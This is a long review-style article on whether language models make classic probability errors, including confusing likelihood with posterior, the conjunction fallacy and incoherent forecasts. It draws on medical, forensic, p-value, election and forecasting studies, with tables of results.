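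The other four cases described patients and left the respondent to judge how strong the test was. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) repeated them with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The published medians allow a rough estimate of how much weight each group gave a positive result. Dividing the odds after the result by the odds before it gives an implied likelihood ratio, and the same calculation on the reference ranges gives a standard of comparison.

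| Implied likelihood ratio of a positive result | Pneumonia | Breast cancer | Cardiac ischaemia | Urinary tract infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.6 | 15 to 33 | 2.0 to 2.7 | about 9 |
| o1-preview | 8 | 10 | 2.3 | 51 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 6 | 86 | 26 |
| Clinicians | 5 | 19 | 21 | 16 |

The ratios are approximate because the medians before and after the test may come from different people or runs. But they show that a posterior can be wrong without either of the classic errors. For breast cancer, the clinicians' median after a positive mammogram was 50%, against a reference range of 3% to 9%. They gave the mammogram about the right weight but started too high, at 5%, when the reference prior was 0.2% to 0.3%. GPT-4's median of 7.8% was within the reference range, but 7.8% is also the answer to the textbook mammogram problem, so GPT-4 may have recalled it.

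GPT-4 most clearly made one of the classic errors on cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart. It put the probability of ischaemia at 2.5% before a stress test and 69% after a positive result, when the correct figure after the test was between 2% and 11%. A model that used the correct accuracy figures for the test but ignored the base rate would have answered between 67% and 73%. But a model that estimated the test's true-positive rate, the share of ischaemia cases it catches, at 69% and repeated that number would have given the same answer. Rodman and colleagues didn't ask GPT-4 for the true-positive rate, so we can't tell which error it made.

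On that case o1-preview went from 5% to 11%, almost exactly the right update. It did much worse on the urinary tract infection, where it answered 90% and the top of the reference range was 8.3%. The question called this case an infection, but the patient had bacteria in the urine without one. Rodman and colleagues think that GPT-4 accepted the label, and o1-preview may have done the same. o1-preview's average error after the positive result was 78 percentage points, compared with 62 for the clinicians. Its performance was therefore not superhuman in this experiment, although Brodeur and colleagues say it was in all of them.

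Medical studies from 2026 don't settle whether models confuse the two probabilities. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found nearly perfect scores on multiple-choice questions, with errors concentrated in items that required Bayesian reasoning or involved changing scientific knowledge. On the hardest items, models from different families chose the same wrong options. Comparing those options with the likelihoods in the questions would be a simple way to check for this confusion. In *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, Heston and Hwang (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 sort 384 patient profiles by their risk of a blood clot in the lung, which tests how the model estimates a prior, not how it updates one.

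### Matching evidence in court

The prosecutor's fallacy has serious consequences because the false-positive rate in forensic work can be tiny. Suppose one innocent person in 10,000 would match a trace from a crime scene, and the culprit could be anyone in a city of 500,000. About 50 innocent people would match, along with the culprit, so a match alone makes a suspect's guilt only about 2% probable, while someone who commits the fallacy would conclude that it is 99.99% probable.

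*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes a case in which the evidence was a matching zipper pull tab, and the prosecutor argued that a match by chance was very unlikely. It is easy to confuse this with the claim that the defendant is unlikely to be innocent given the match, because the two statements sound alike in ordinary language. Current recommendations are for experts to report a likelihood ratio rather than a probability of guilt or innocence.

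Nobody appears to have tested whether models make this mistake. The nearest study, *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues, 2025), compared a standard model with one that had extra forensic knowledge. The model with extra knowledge assessed the testimony more critically, according to NYU Shanghai's *AI Models Show Promise in Evaluating Complex Forensic Evidence in Legal Contexts*. But a model could do that and still mistake the examiner's match probability for the probability that the defendant is innocent.

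### Reading p-values

Scientists make a similar mistake with p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis (usually that there is no effect) is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) points out. In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) recount a 2002 study in which psychologists and their students judged whether six statements about a p-value were true. All six were false, but none of the 44 students and only 6 of the 30 staff who taught statistics rejected them all.

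McShane and colleagues tested twelve models in August and September 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later added o3-mini. In one question, 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B. The model had to say whether a new patient was more likely to recover on Drug A. All the ChatGPT models and most of the others chose "more likely" much less often when the p-value was 0.051 than when it was 0.049. Adding a list of principles to the prompt, including a warning that a p-value is not the probability of a hypothesis, didn't help.

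The models were treating 0.05 as a boundary between a real effect and no effect. That is a failure, but a different one from mistaking the probability of the evidence for the probability of the hypothesis. A model that read 0.051 as a 5.1% chance of no difference would still back Drug A. McShane and colleagues note that, with no prior information about the drugs, the probability that A is better is 1 − p/2, which falls only from 97.55% to 97.45% as p rises from 0.049 to 0.051.

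For *Are ChatGPT and Copilot Reliable for Health Education on Statistical Testing?*, Rovetta and Mansournia asked ChatGPT 3.5 in early 2024 what a p-value is. It correctly described a p-value as the probability of the results if the null hypothesis is true. But a few paragraphs later, when explaining confidence intervals, it said that a population mean is "unlikely to be" a value outside the interval. That is a claim about the probability of a hypothesis, which the interval alone can't support. The finding comes from one conversation with an obsolete model.

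### Counts instead of percentages

Stating these problems in natural frequencies, meaning counts of cases, helps people and leaves no conditional probability to invert. If models confuse the two probabilities, they should give the likelihood as their answer less often with this wording. The existing tests are too small to show whether they do.

*Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) gave ChatGPT 3.5 the mammogram problem in counts. In March 2023, the model answered 7.7%, which is almost right. However, it had turned the counts back into probabilities and added the false-positive rate, 0.096, without first multiplying it by 0.99, the proportion of women who are healthy. This omission hardly matters when a disease is rare, but at a base rate of 30% it would lower the answer from 78% to 71%. In August 2023, the model answered "around 40-50%", which matches neither classic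 error.

*Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (2025) prompted Gemini and ChatGPT to solve a puzzle about a hidden card using Gigerenzer's natural frequencies. Gemini changed one percentage to a count, left the others as percentages and reached the right conclusion by a faulty argument. ChatGPT solved the puzzle with Bayes' theorem before solving it again with 1,000 imagined cases, so the counts can't have helped it find the answer.

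### Likelihood or resemblance?

Li and Rui's question about Adam, the student who resembled an agricultural scientist, offers indirect evidence. The models' likelihoods and posteriors were both almost perfectly correlated with their similarity ratings. If a model answers a question about P(H|E) with its estimate of P(E|H), its likelihoods and posteriors should rise and fall together like this.

They would also do so if the model based both answers on resemblance. It would then use how well Adam fits the field to estimate both how probable the description is for an agriculture student and how probable the field is for Adam. A correlation can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't depend on how high the numbers are.

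GPT-4o's answer for agricultural and veterinary science counts against the simple form of the confusion. If the model had repeated its stated P(E|H), its posterior would have been 81%, and if it had ignored the base rate, the result would have been 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.75), or 52%. It answered 44%, which is closer to base-rate neglect. This is only one field and one model, and GPT-4o may not have used its stated likelihoods at all.

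### The missing experiment

Few studies have collected the data needed to isolate this error in models. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy, comes close because it asks a model separately for the prior, the posterior, and the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. A researcher could therefore check whether the posterior matches the likelihood or the answer that ignores the base rate. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) also measures priors, likelihoods and posteriors, but compares their ratios between pairs of hypotheses. Ignoring the base rates and repeating the likelihoods both make the posterior ratio equal the likelihood ratio, so this design can't distinguish the two errors.

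A better experiment would use newly written problems about an invented test with a meaningless name, so that the result doesn't resemble anything. It would vary the base rate and both test rates independently, avoiding pairs of rates that add up to 100%. Each model would answer each version many times, seeing one version at a time, and the researcher would classify each answer separately because an average could hide two different errors. The researcher would also ask each model for P(E|H) in a separate session to check that it had understood the problem.

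Half of the problems should then use real tests, as in the medical cases, but leave out the test rates so that the model has to supply its own figures. GPT-4 went wrong on problems of this kind, and we know least about how current models handle them. Running each problem with and without reasoning would also be useful. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when updating but did far better once they could reason and run code, so any confusion between the two probabilities may appear only when a model has to answer immediately.

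## Do models judge a combination of events likelier than one of its parts?

Models do sometimes judge a combination of events likelier than one of its parts, but less often than people, and rarely on the famous problem psychologists use to test for this error. GPT-5 made the error in 19% of its judgments about a US election, compared with 59% for people. A fast decision model tested in autumn 2026 was wrong more than half the time on newly written problems.

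### The rule and the Linda problem

For any two events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

When A happens, B either happens too or it doesn't, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). The last term can't be negative, so P(A and B) can't be higher than P(A). Judging it higher is the conjunction fallacy. Similarly, P(A or B) can't be lower than P(A), and judging it lower is the disjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, apparently because it sounds more like her.

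This error is close to mistaking the likelihood for the posterior. Linda's description is more probable for a feminist bank teller than for bank tellers in general. Adding a detail to a hypothesis can raise P(E|H) but never P(H|E).

Critics have argued that people who choose the second answer may not be reasoning badly. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean plausible or fitting. "Bank teller" can also suggest a bank teller who isn't a feminist when it appears next to "bank teller and feminist". Someone who reads it that way is comparing P(A and B) with P(A and not B), and either can be larger. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, reply that the fallacy persists in experiments designed to rule out such misreadings.

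The same defence could apply to a model, because it learns what "probable" means from people's writing. The defence is weaker when the prompt is explicitly a test of probability, and it fails when a model's answer includes the conjunction rule but violates it. It also carries little weight when a model gives separate numerical estimates for a combination and its parts. Even where the defence holds, a program that treats the answer as a probability will still make errors.

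### Reworded problems in 2023 and 2024

The Linda problem is so well known that a model may simply have learned the answer. Suri and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), therefore wrote a new problem about a woman with long hair and a colourful coat, reading in the corner of a café. GPT-3.5 wrongly judged a combination of events likelier than one of its parts.

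In *Analyzing Large language models chatbots*, Peruchini and Teixeira (2024) compared chatbots' answers to the Linda problem and a new problem about Mary, a 22-year-old science student who is vegetarian, jogs and has three dogs. In April 2024, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Gemini whether Mary was more likely to be a waitress or a waitress active in the environmental cause. The chatbots chose between two statements in the short version and ranked eight in the long version. Each chatbot answered each version 68 times.

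| | ChatGPT: correct | ChatGPT: mentioned the rule or fallacy | Gemini: correct | Gemini: mentioned the rule or fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda, short | 99% | 99% | 93% | 99% |
| Mary, short | 43% | 0% | 59% | 0% |
| Linda, long | 56% | 26% | 16% | 43% |
| Mary, long | 26% | 0% | 41% | 0% |

Neither chatbot ever linked the Mary problem to the conjunction fallacy. On the long Linda problem, Gemini mentioned the conjunction rule or the fallacy far more often than it ranked the statements correctly. In one reply, ChatGPT defined the fallacy accurately but then ranked "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller."

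The figures for Mary understate Gemini's performance. In 32% of its short answers, Gemini made no clear choice, for instance by calling the two statements equally probable. It chose the combination outright only about 9% of the time. ChatGPT's 43% overstates its performance, because only 19% of its answers gave a sound reason. In one correct answer, for example, the reason it gave was that waitressing is a common job.

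Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, ran a larger test on nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They call a model "token-biased" if changing words that don't affect the logic shifts its answers in a predictable direction. In one experiment, they wrote 400 pairs of problems. The longer option in each pair added either a detail that suited the story or an irrelevant one. In a typical story, Michelle is hungry and finds her refrigerator empty. The options are that she will buy food or that she will buy food because there is nothing to eat at home.

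If the added detail made no difference, a model should fail about equally often on the suitable and irrelevant versions. GPT-4o solved only the irrelevant version in 360 pairs and only the suitable version in 5. Jiang and colleagues count this as token bias, but we would also expect it if the model judged by resemblance, as people do with Linda. An irrelevant detail makes the combination sound less plausible, so a model can reject it without knowing the rule. GPT-4o could apply the rule, however, since it got nearly all the problems right when the prompt included three solved examples.

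Another experiment tested whether the name "Linda" helps models solve these problems. Before each of 500 problems, the models saw one solved example, either the Linda problem or a version about a man called Bob. Llama 3 70B solved 253 problems only after seeing the Linda example and 18 only after seeing the Bob example. For GPT-4o the counts were 14 and 18, so the Linda example gave it no advantage, although it did when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. But the two examples differ in more than the name. Bob is an environmentalist whose job at a renewable energy company suits him, whereas Linda's job in a bank doesn't suit her. The correct option is also listed second in the Bob example and first in the Linda example. The experiment therefore shows that the models depended heavily on the example, but the name may not be the reason.

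Replacing a celebrity with an unknown person had a weaker effect. One problem asked whether a Taylor Swift tour was more likely to open with a flop, or to open with a flop and go on to sell a million tickets. Changing her name to Lauren generally made the models more accurate, but the improvement was statistically significant in only 19 of the 54 combinations of model and prompt. *Meaningless is better* (2024) replaced bias-inducing words with meaningless strings, which also improved models' logical reasoning.

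### GPT-5 and the 2020 election

Imannezhad and colleagues used problems without stereotypes. Their human data came from Huang and colleagues, who asked 1,451 Americans for 78 probabilities each shortly before the 2020 presidential election. The questions were about either Ohio, Missouri and Michigan or Georgia, Montana and Nevada. Participants first judged each candidate's chance of winning each state. They then judged combinations of events joined by "and", such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, or by "or", such as Trump winning Nevada or Biden winning Georgia. Other questions were conditional, such as Biden's chance in Michigan if Trump won Missouri.

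In November 2025, Imannezhad and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5 in 553 sessions, one for each participant in two of Huang's four groups. In each session, they told the model to answer as someone of that participant's age, gender, education and home state. They then repeated the original instructions, which asked for quick, intuitive estimates from 0 to 100, as if the election result were unknown. GPT-5 could see these instructions and its last seven questions and answers, a limit that roughly imitates human memory. It had no web access and used its default reasoning level, medium.

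| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" rated above at least one part | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those errors where it was above both parts | 37% | 0.5% |
| "A or B" rated below at least one part | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of those errors where it was below both parts | 40% | 0.5% |
| Average error in the total for one state (should be 100%) | 25 points | 0.004 points |
| Average error in the total for two states (should be 100%) | 125 points | 0.1 points |

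The last two rows test whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%. One state has two possible winners, and two states have four possible combinations of winners. People's totals for two states differed from 100% by an average of 125 percentage points, which means many totals must have exceeded 200%.

The memory limit may partly explain why GPT-5 did so well on single states. Those six questions came first, so if the model had already given Trump's chance in Ohio, it could subtract that answer from 100 to get Biden's. By the time it reached most of the combinations, it no longer had access to its single-state answers and would have had to estimate the parts again to keep each combination's probability below theirs.

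The 18.8% also counts every violation, however small. GPT-5 gave Biden about a 9% chance in Missouri, a strongly Republican state. If Biden won there, he would almost certainly win Ohio too, so the chance of his winning both should be just under 9%. An answer of 10% for both would be a conjunction fallacy, though a trivial one. GPT-5's average violations were close to zero, while many people's were large.

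GPT-5's estimates favoured Biden by 39 points in Michigan and Trump by 84 in Montana, so its low error rate didn't come from giving every event a similar probability. In 100 further sessions about the 2028 election, with unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates, conjunction errors fell to 12.9% and disjunction errors to 14.7%, so knowledge of the election result doesn't seem to explain the low error rate either.

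### The comparison with quantum models

Some psychologists explain the conjunction fallacy with the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that the brain is a quantum computer. Their models represent a person's beliefs as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the two. Answering "yes" turns the arrow to the "yes" direction, which changes the probability of the next answer.

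Suppose that "feminist" lies 30 degrees from the arrow, and "bank teller" lies 45 degrees beyond that. The probability of "feminist" is cos² 30°, or 75%, and that of "bank teller" is cos² 75°, or 7%. In a model that Busemeyer and colleagues proposed in 2011, people consider the likelier event first. Saying yes to "feminist" turns the arrow to that direction, 45 degrees from "bank teller", which then has a probability of 50%. The probability of the combination is 0.75 × 0.50, or 37.5%. This is far above the 7% for "bank teller" alone, but it can't exceed the 75% for "feminist", because the second factor is never more than 1.

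This model therefore allows a combination to be judged likelier than one of its parts but never likelier than both. It also requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%, and it predicts that conjunction and disjunction errors occur together. GPT-5's answers fit this pattern. The correlation between its rates of the two errors across sessions was 0.97, compared with 0.03 across people. Huang and colleagues' newer quantum model adds noise and fits people's answers better, because it allows the errors that GPT-5 almost never made.

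Imannezhad and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's reasoning resembles a noise-free quantum model, but they compared patterns of errors and did not fit the quantum model to GPT-5's numbers. They also warn that the correlation may be a side effect of GPT-5 making so few errors.

The design of the questions suggests a simpler explanation, because every conjunction in the experiment is the opposite of one of the disjunctions. For example, "Trump wins both Ohio and Missouri" is the opposite of "Biden wins Ohio or Missouri". Suppose a model gives Trump 70% in Ohio and 72% for both states, which is a conjunction error. If its probabilities for opposites add up to 100%, it gives Biden 30% in Ohio and 28% for "Ohio or Missouri", which is a disjunction error. For a model like GPT-5, whose probabilities for opposites add up to nearly 100%, the two error rates should be nearly equal and rise and fall together,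 whatever causes the errors.

Even a close fit wouldn't show that quantum mathematics is needed. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) shows that no Bayesian model can produce the conjunction fallacy, but some classical models can if answering one question can affect the next. The comparison does show that GPT-5 doesn't simply make the same errors as people less often.

### Other models of 2026

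Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, dispute that GPT-5 has a consistent internal model of probability. They asked 29 other models yes-or-no questions, with reasoning switched off or reduced where possible. In some questions, it is probable that Savir and Ashwin will both be at a party, and the model has to answer whether it is probable that Savir will be there, which it must be. Other questions test the reverse inference, which is invalid because two independent events can each have a probability of 60% while the chance of both is only 36%.

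The table shows how often six of the models were right. The first two columns differ in which person the question asked about. The last two differ in whether the events were two people attending a party or one person attending an event and giving a presentation.

| | Both to one: first person | Both to one: second person | Each to both: two people | Each to both: one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
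| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 23% | 66% | 95% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 93% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3 0.6B answered yes to almost everything, so its perfect score in the first column isn't evidence of correct reasoning. Both kinds of question are necessary to reveal this. GPT-5.4-mini leaned towards no, which could account for some of its errors. It may also have read the question as being about Savir coming without Ashwin, as people may do with the Linda problem.

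Sonnet's 56% may not be a failure either. If Savir is giving a presentation at the event, he has to attend it, so "probably both" follows. Hasan and colleagues show that wording can change a model's answer. But they didn't test GPT-5, and yes-or-no answers with little or no reasoning are weak evidence about a model that could reason before giving a number.

Jev, a model that returns a choice with probabilities instead of writing text, shows the clearest failure. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) asked it whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original problem correctly all 500 times, but it answered an edited version wrongly all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95% in the wrong answers.

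Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote 30 more scenarios and ran each one 500 times. Jev was wrong in 54% of its answers. It was wrong every time on nine scenarios and right every time on eleven. In two others, reversing the order of the options changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%. Most of the repetitions gave the same result, so the 15,000 answers are weaker evidence than their number suggests, but 30 scenarios are enough to show that the result on the edited problem wasn't a fluke.

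Jev can't write out its reasoning, so we can't assume that a chatbot would do as badly. The same scenarios would be a good test for current reasoning models, which have rarely been tested on unfamiliar versions of the problem.

### Forecasting questions

Forecasts offer a test without stereotypes or trick wording. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, combined pairs of related questions about future events and asked models for each probability separately. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. The check has a lower limit as well as an upper one:

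P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

If two events each have an 80% probability, the chance of both must be between 60% and 80%. Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, and they ignore very small violations. By their formula, rating a combination at 60% and one of its parts at 50% only just counts as a failure, though a smaller gap is enough near 0 or 100%. Many of GPT-5's errors about the election might not count as failures by this measure.

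*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested whether models' forecasts follow the rule that an outcome can't be more probable than another outcome it implies. The conjunction rule is an example, since "A and B" implies A. Most of the models had excellent scores. However, the test compared outcomes within a single event, and probabilities are easier to keep consistent when they belong to the same question.

Developers can also have the model calculate in code. The instructions for the forecasting agent in *AlphaBet* (2026) tell it "never" to combine probabilities without using code. Code that multiplies P(A) by P(B|A) can't break the conjunction rule, because P(B|A) is at most 1. But the agent must first identify the two claims in a question. One of Tversky and Kahneman's original problems asked whether Mr P. had killed an employee, or had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. The second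 option adds a claim about motive without using the word "and".

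## Do a model's separate probability judgments fit together?

A model's separate probability judgments often don't fit together, although the inconsistencies are small in the best current models when the prompt contains the relevant evidence. In an October 2026 test, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the answers implied by its other probabilities by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 5.5's differed by 6.1. In the models researchers have tested, forecasts of real events are much less consistent, at least when each question comes in a separate conversation.

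### A test that needs no answer key

Nobody can score a forecast of the 2028 US presidential election yet, but we can check whether a model's forecasts of it are consistent. A Democrat will either win or not, so the probabilities of these two outcomes must add up to 100%. In separate conversations, Qwen-2.5-32B gave a 60% probability that a Democrat would win and a 50% probability that one wouldn't. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, although we can't tell which.

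A bookmaker can exploit this conflict with a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss. Someone who gives an event a probability of 60% should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. The bookmaker could therefore sell the forecaster a ticket on a Democratic win for 0.60 and a ticket on any other result for 0.50. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the forecaster spends 1.10, gets back 1, and loses 0.10 whoever wins. If the two probabilities added up to only 0.90, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the forecaster instead and make the same profit.

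For any set of events, write q for the probability of each event and s for the number of tickets the forecaster buys on it (negative if selling). The forecaster's total gain is:

gain = sum of s × (1 − q) over the events that happen, minus sum of s × q over those that don't

A Dutch book exists if some choice of s makes this total negative in every possible outcome. Such an s exists exactly when the probabilities break the rules of probability.

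Incoherence also makes forecasts less accurate. Suppose the forecaster changes 60% and 50% to 55% and 45%. The sum of the two squared errors falls from 0.410 to 0.405 if a Democrat wins and from 0.610 to 0.605 otherwise. Every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent replacement with a lower total squared error whatever happens, but the improvement can be tiny.

Coherent probabilities can still be useless, since a forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question never contradicts itself about an event and its opposite. Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found that models whose confidence looked well calibrated were less confident on the logically easier question 31% of the time. Common methods of reducing calibration error left these violations unchanged.

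### Answers pulled towards 50%

Early tests found a pattern in the incoherence. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about the weather on a random day in England, and half were about politics and society, such as Britain and Greece leaving the EU. For each pair, the models gave separate probabilities for A, for B, for both, for at least one, and for each without the other. Zhu and Griffiths combined these into sums that must equal zero, including:

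P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The errors depended on the balance of plus and minus signs. Sums with equal numbers of each, like the first, stayed closest to zero, while sums with more pluses, like the second, came out too high. People's answers show the same pattern. The larger model in each family had smaller errors, but no model was fully coherent.

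Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times, sampling the models' words at random according to their learned probabilities. The answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0 or 100%, which is again the pattern seen in people.

A theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler predicts both patterns. It supposes that people judge an event by imagining N cases and counting the number, x, in which it happens. Because a small sample is unreliable, they also take account of a prior, which has the same effect as adding β cases where the event happens and β where it doesn't. Their estimate is (x + β) / (N + 2β). If θ is the underlying probability of the event, the average estimate is:

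θ × N/(N + 2β) + β/(N + 2β)

With eight imagined cases and β = 1, the formula becomes 0.8θ + 0.1, so an event with a probability of 10% gets an estimate of 18%, and one with a probability of 90% gets 82%. Suppose A has a probability of 30%, "B and not A" 20%, and "A or B" 50%. The estimates are 34%, 26% and 50%, so the second sum is 10 points instead of zero. In the first sum, the errors in the added estimates cancel those in the subtracted ones. The upside-down U arises because the count x varies most when θ is 50%.

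The case for applying this theory to language models is much weaker. Zhu and Griffiths argue that predicting the next word amounts to Bayesian inference about the process that produced the text. But their derivation assumes that word order doesn't matter and that the probability a model reports matches the one it has inferred. They also acknowledge that their results fit equally well with a rival theory in which random noise corrupts each imagined case.

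Newer systems fit the theory only in part. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, the fast decision model that often failed reworded Linda problems, and Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning switched off. Each of the 160 test items had three possible labels, exactly one of them correct. In 100 items, the labels were that one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. For each label, the researchers asked separately whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. Coherent probabilities must average 33% across the three labels for the first question and 67% for each of the other two questions, whichever label is correct.

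Jev averaged 38% for single labels, so its probabilities for the three labels added up to 114%. If a pull towards 50% caused this, the averages for the other two questions should be about 62%. Jev did average 62% when asked whether one of the other two labels applied, but it averaged 67% when asked the equivalent question of whether the label was "not" the one named. The probabilities Qwen3.8-27B gave to "yes" as its next word don't fit the theory at all, because they added up to only 71% for the three labels.

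### Forecasts as prices

Paleka and colleagues applied the betting idea to ten rules that forecasts should obey. To work out the profit that a trader could guarantee, they treat a model's forecasts as the opening prices of an automated market that raises its prices as people buy. For an event with a forecast of p and its opposite with a forecast of q, the profit is:

−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

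Forecasts of 60% and 50%, which should add up to 100%, give a profit of 0.010, about the threshold for failure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also off by ten points in total, but they give a profit of 0.057 because 1% is so close to zero.

The table shows how often o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, failed five of the rules. The first figure in each cell is for questions from prediction websites, and the second is for questions generated from news articles. The last column gives the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score across forecasters, which were models from 2024 with various prompts. It excludes forecasters that did worse than random guessing. A high correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

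| Rule | o1-mini: failures | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Two wordings of A get the same probability | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| P(A and B) is within its limits | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

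Consistency with the rule for conditional probabilities in the fourth row best predicted accuracy. This could be useful for forecasts of distant events, since a researcher can check consistency immediately but may have to wait years for outcomes. However, there were few forecasters, and better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. The error rate on college-level questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38.

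Paleka and colleagues tested whether greater consistency would make forecasts more accurate. They built a program that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusts the answers until they agree. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules the program enforced, but they did not reliably improve on other rules or become more accurate. This doesn't contradict the guarantee that a coherent replacement does better, which covers the total error on a set of questions, not the error on each one. For example, lowering the forecast of a Democratic win from 60% to 55% makes that forecast worse if a Democrat wins.

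### Inferring something first

Many judgments depend on a fact that the prompt doesn't state, such as whether a source is reliable. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven current models stay consistent when they have to infer such a fact. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful, with 85% of its reports correct, or careless, with 55% correct. The prompt gives the sources' track records and the base rate of closures, and the model has to infer whether each source is careful or careless.

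The correct probability that one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful is 25.8%. The Gazette says that the plant will stay open. If it is careful, the probability of closure is 11.4%, and if it is careless, 37.4%. By the law of total probability, the overall probability of closure is:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the answer implied by the parts. The gap is the difference between these two answers in log-odds, measured in natural-log units, not bits. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probability is near 50%.

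Other items were about faulty machines, batteries, and claims that combine several facts. A language model replaced the real names in these claims with invented ones so that the tested models couldn't answer from memory. Most types of item came in two versions, one that gave every number and one that gave only verbal descriptions such as "usually". Potash could calculate the correct answer to every item, and so could measure accuracy separately from coherence.

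A gap can arise because a model's answers change with the wording, or because its judgments conflict however the question is worded. To distinguish the two, Potash worded some items three ways. If an item's gaps are +0.3, 0 and −0.3, they average to zero and the model is only unstable. If all three are +0.3, the conflict persists across wordings. The variance between wordings, σ², measures the noise. To find the persistent part, Potash averaged each item's three gaps, squared the results, took their mean, subtracted σ²/3 and took the square root. The subtraction removes the third of the noise variance that remains after averaging three measurements.

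| Model | Mean gap (log-odds) | Mean gap (points) | Rewording noise | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0 to 0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
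| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

Gemini and GLM have the same mean gap for different reasons. GLM's gaps mostly scatter around zero, so averaging several answers should remove much of its incoherence. Gemini's answers vary about as much with wording, but they center on values that conflict with each other. DeepSeek was almost exactly consistent on most items but far off on a few, so its persistent gap, which gives extra weight to large errors, is larger than its mean gap. These estimates rest on only 57 items, so the intervals are wide, and the zero for Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't show that it is more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol.

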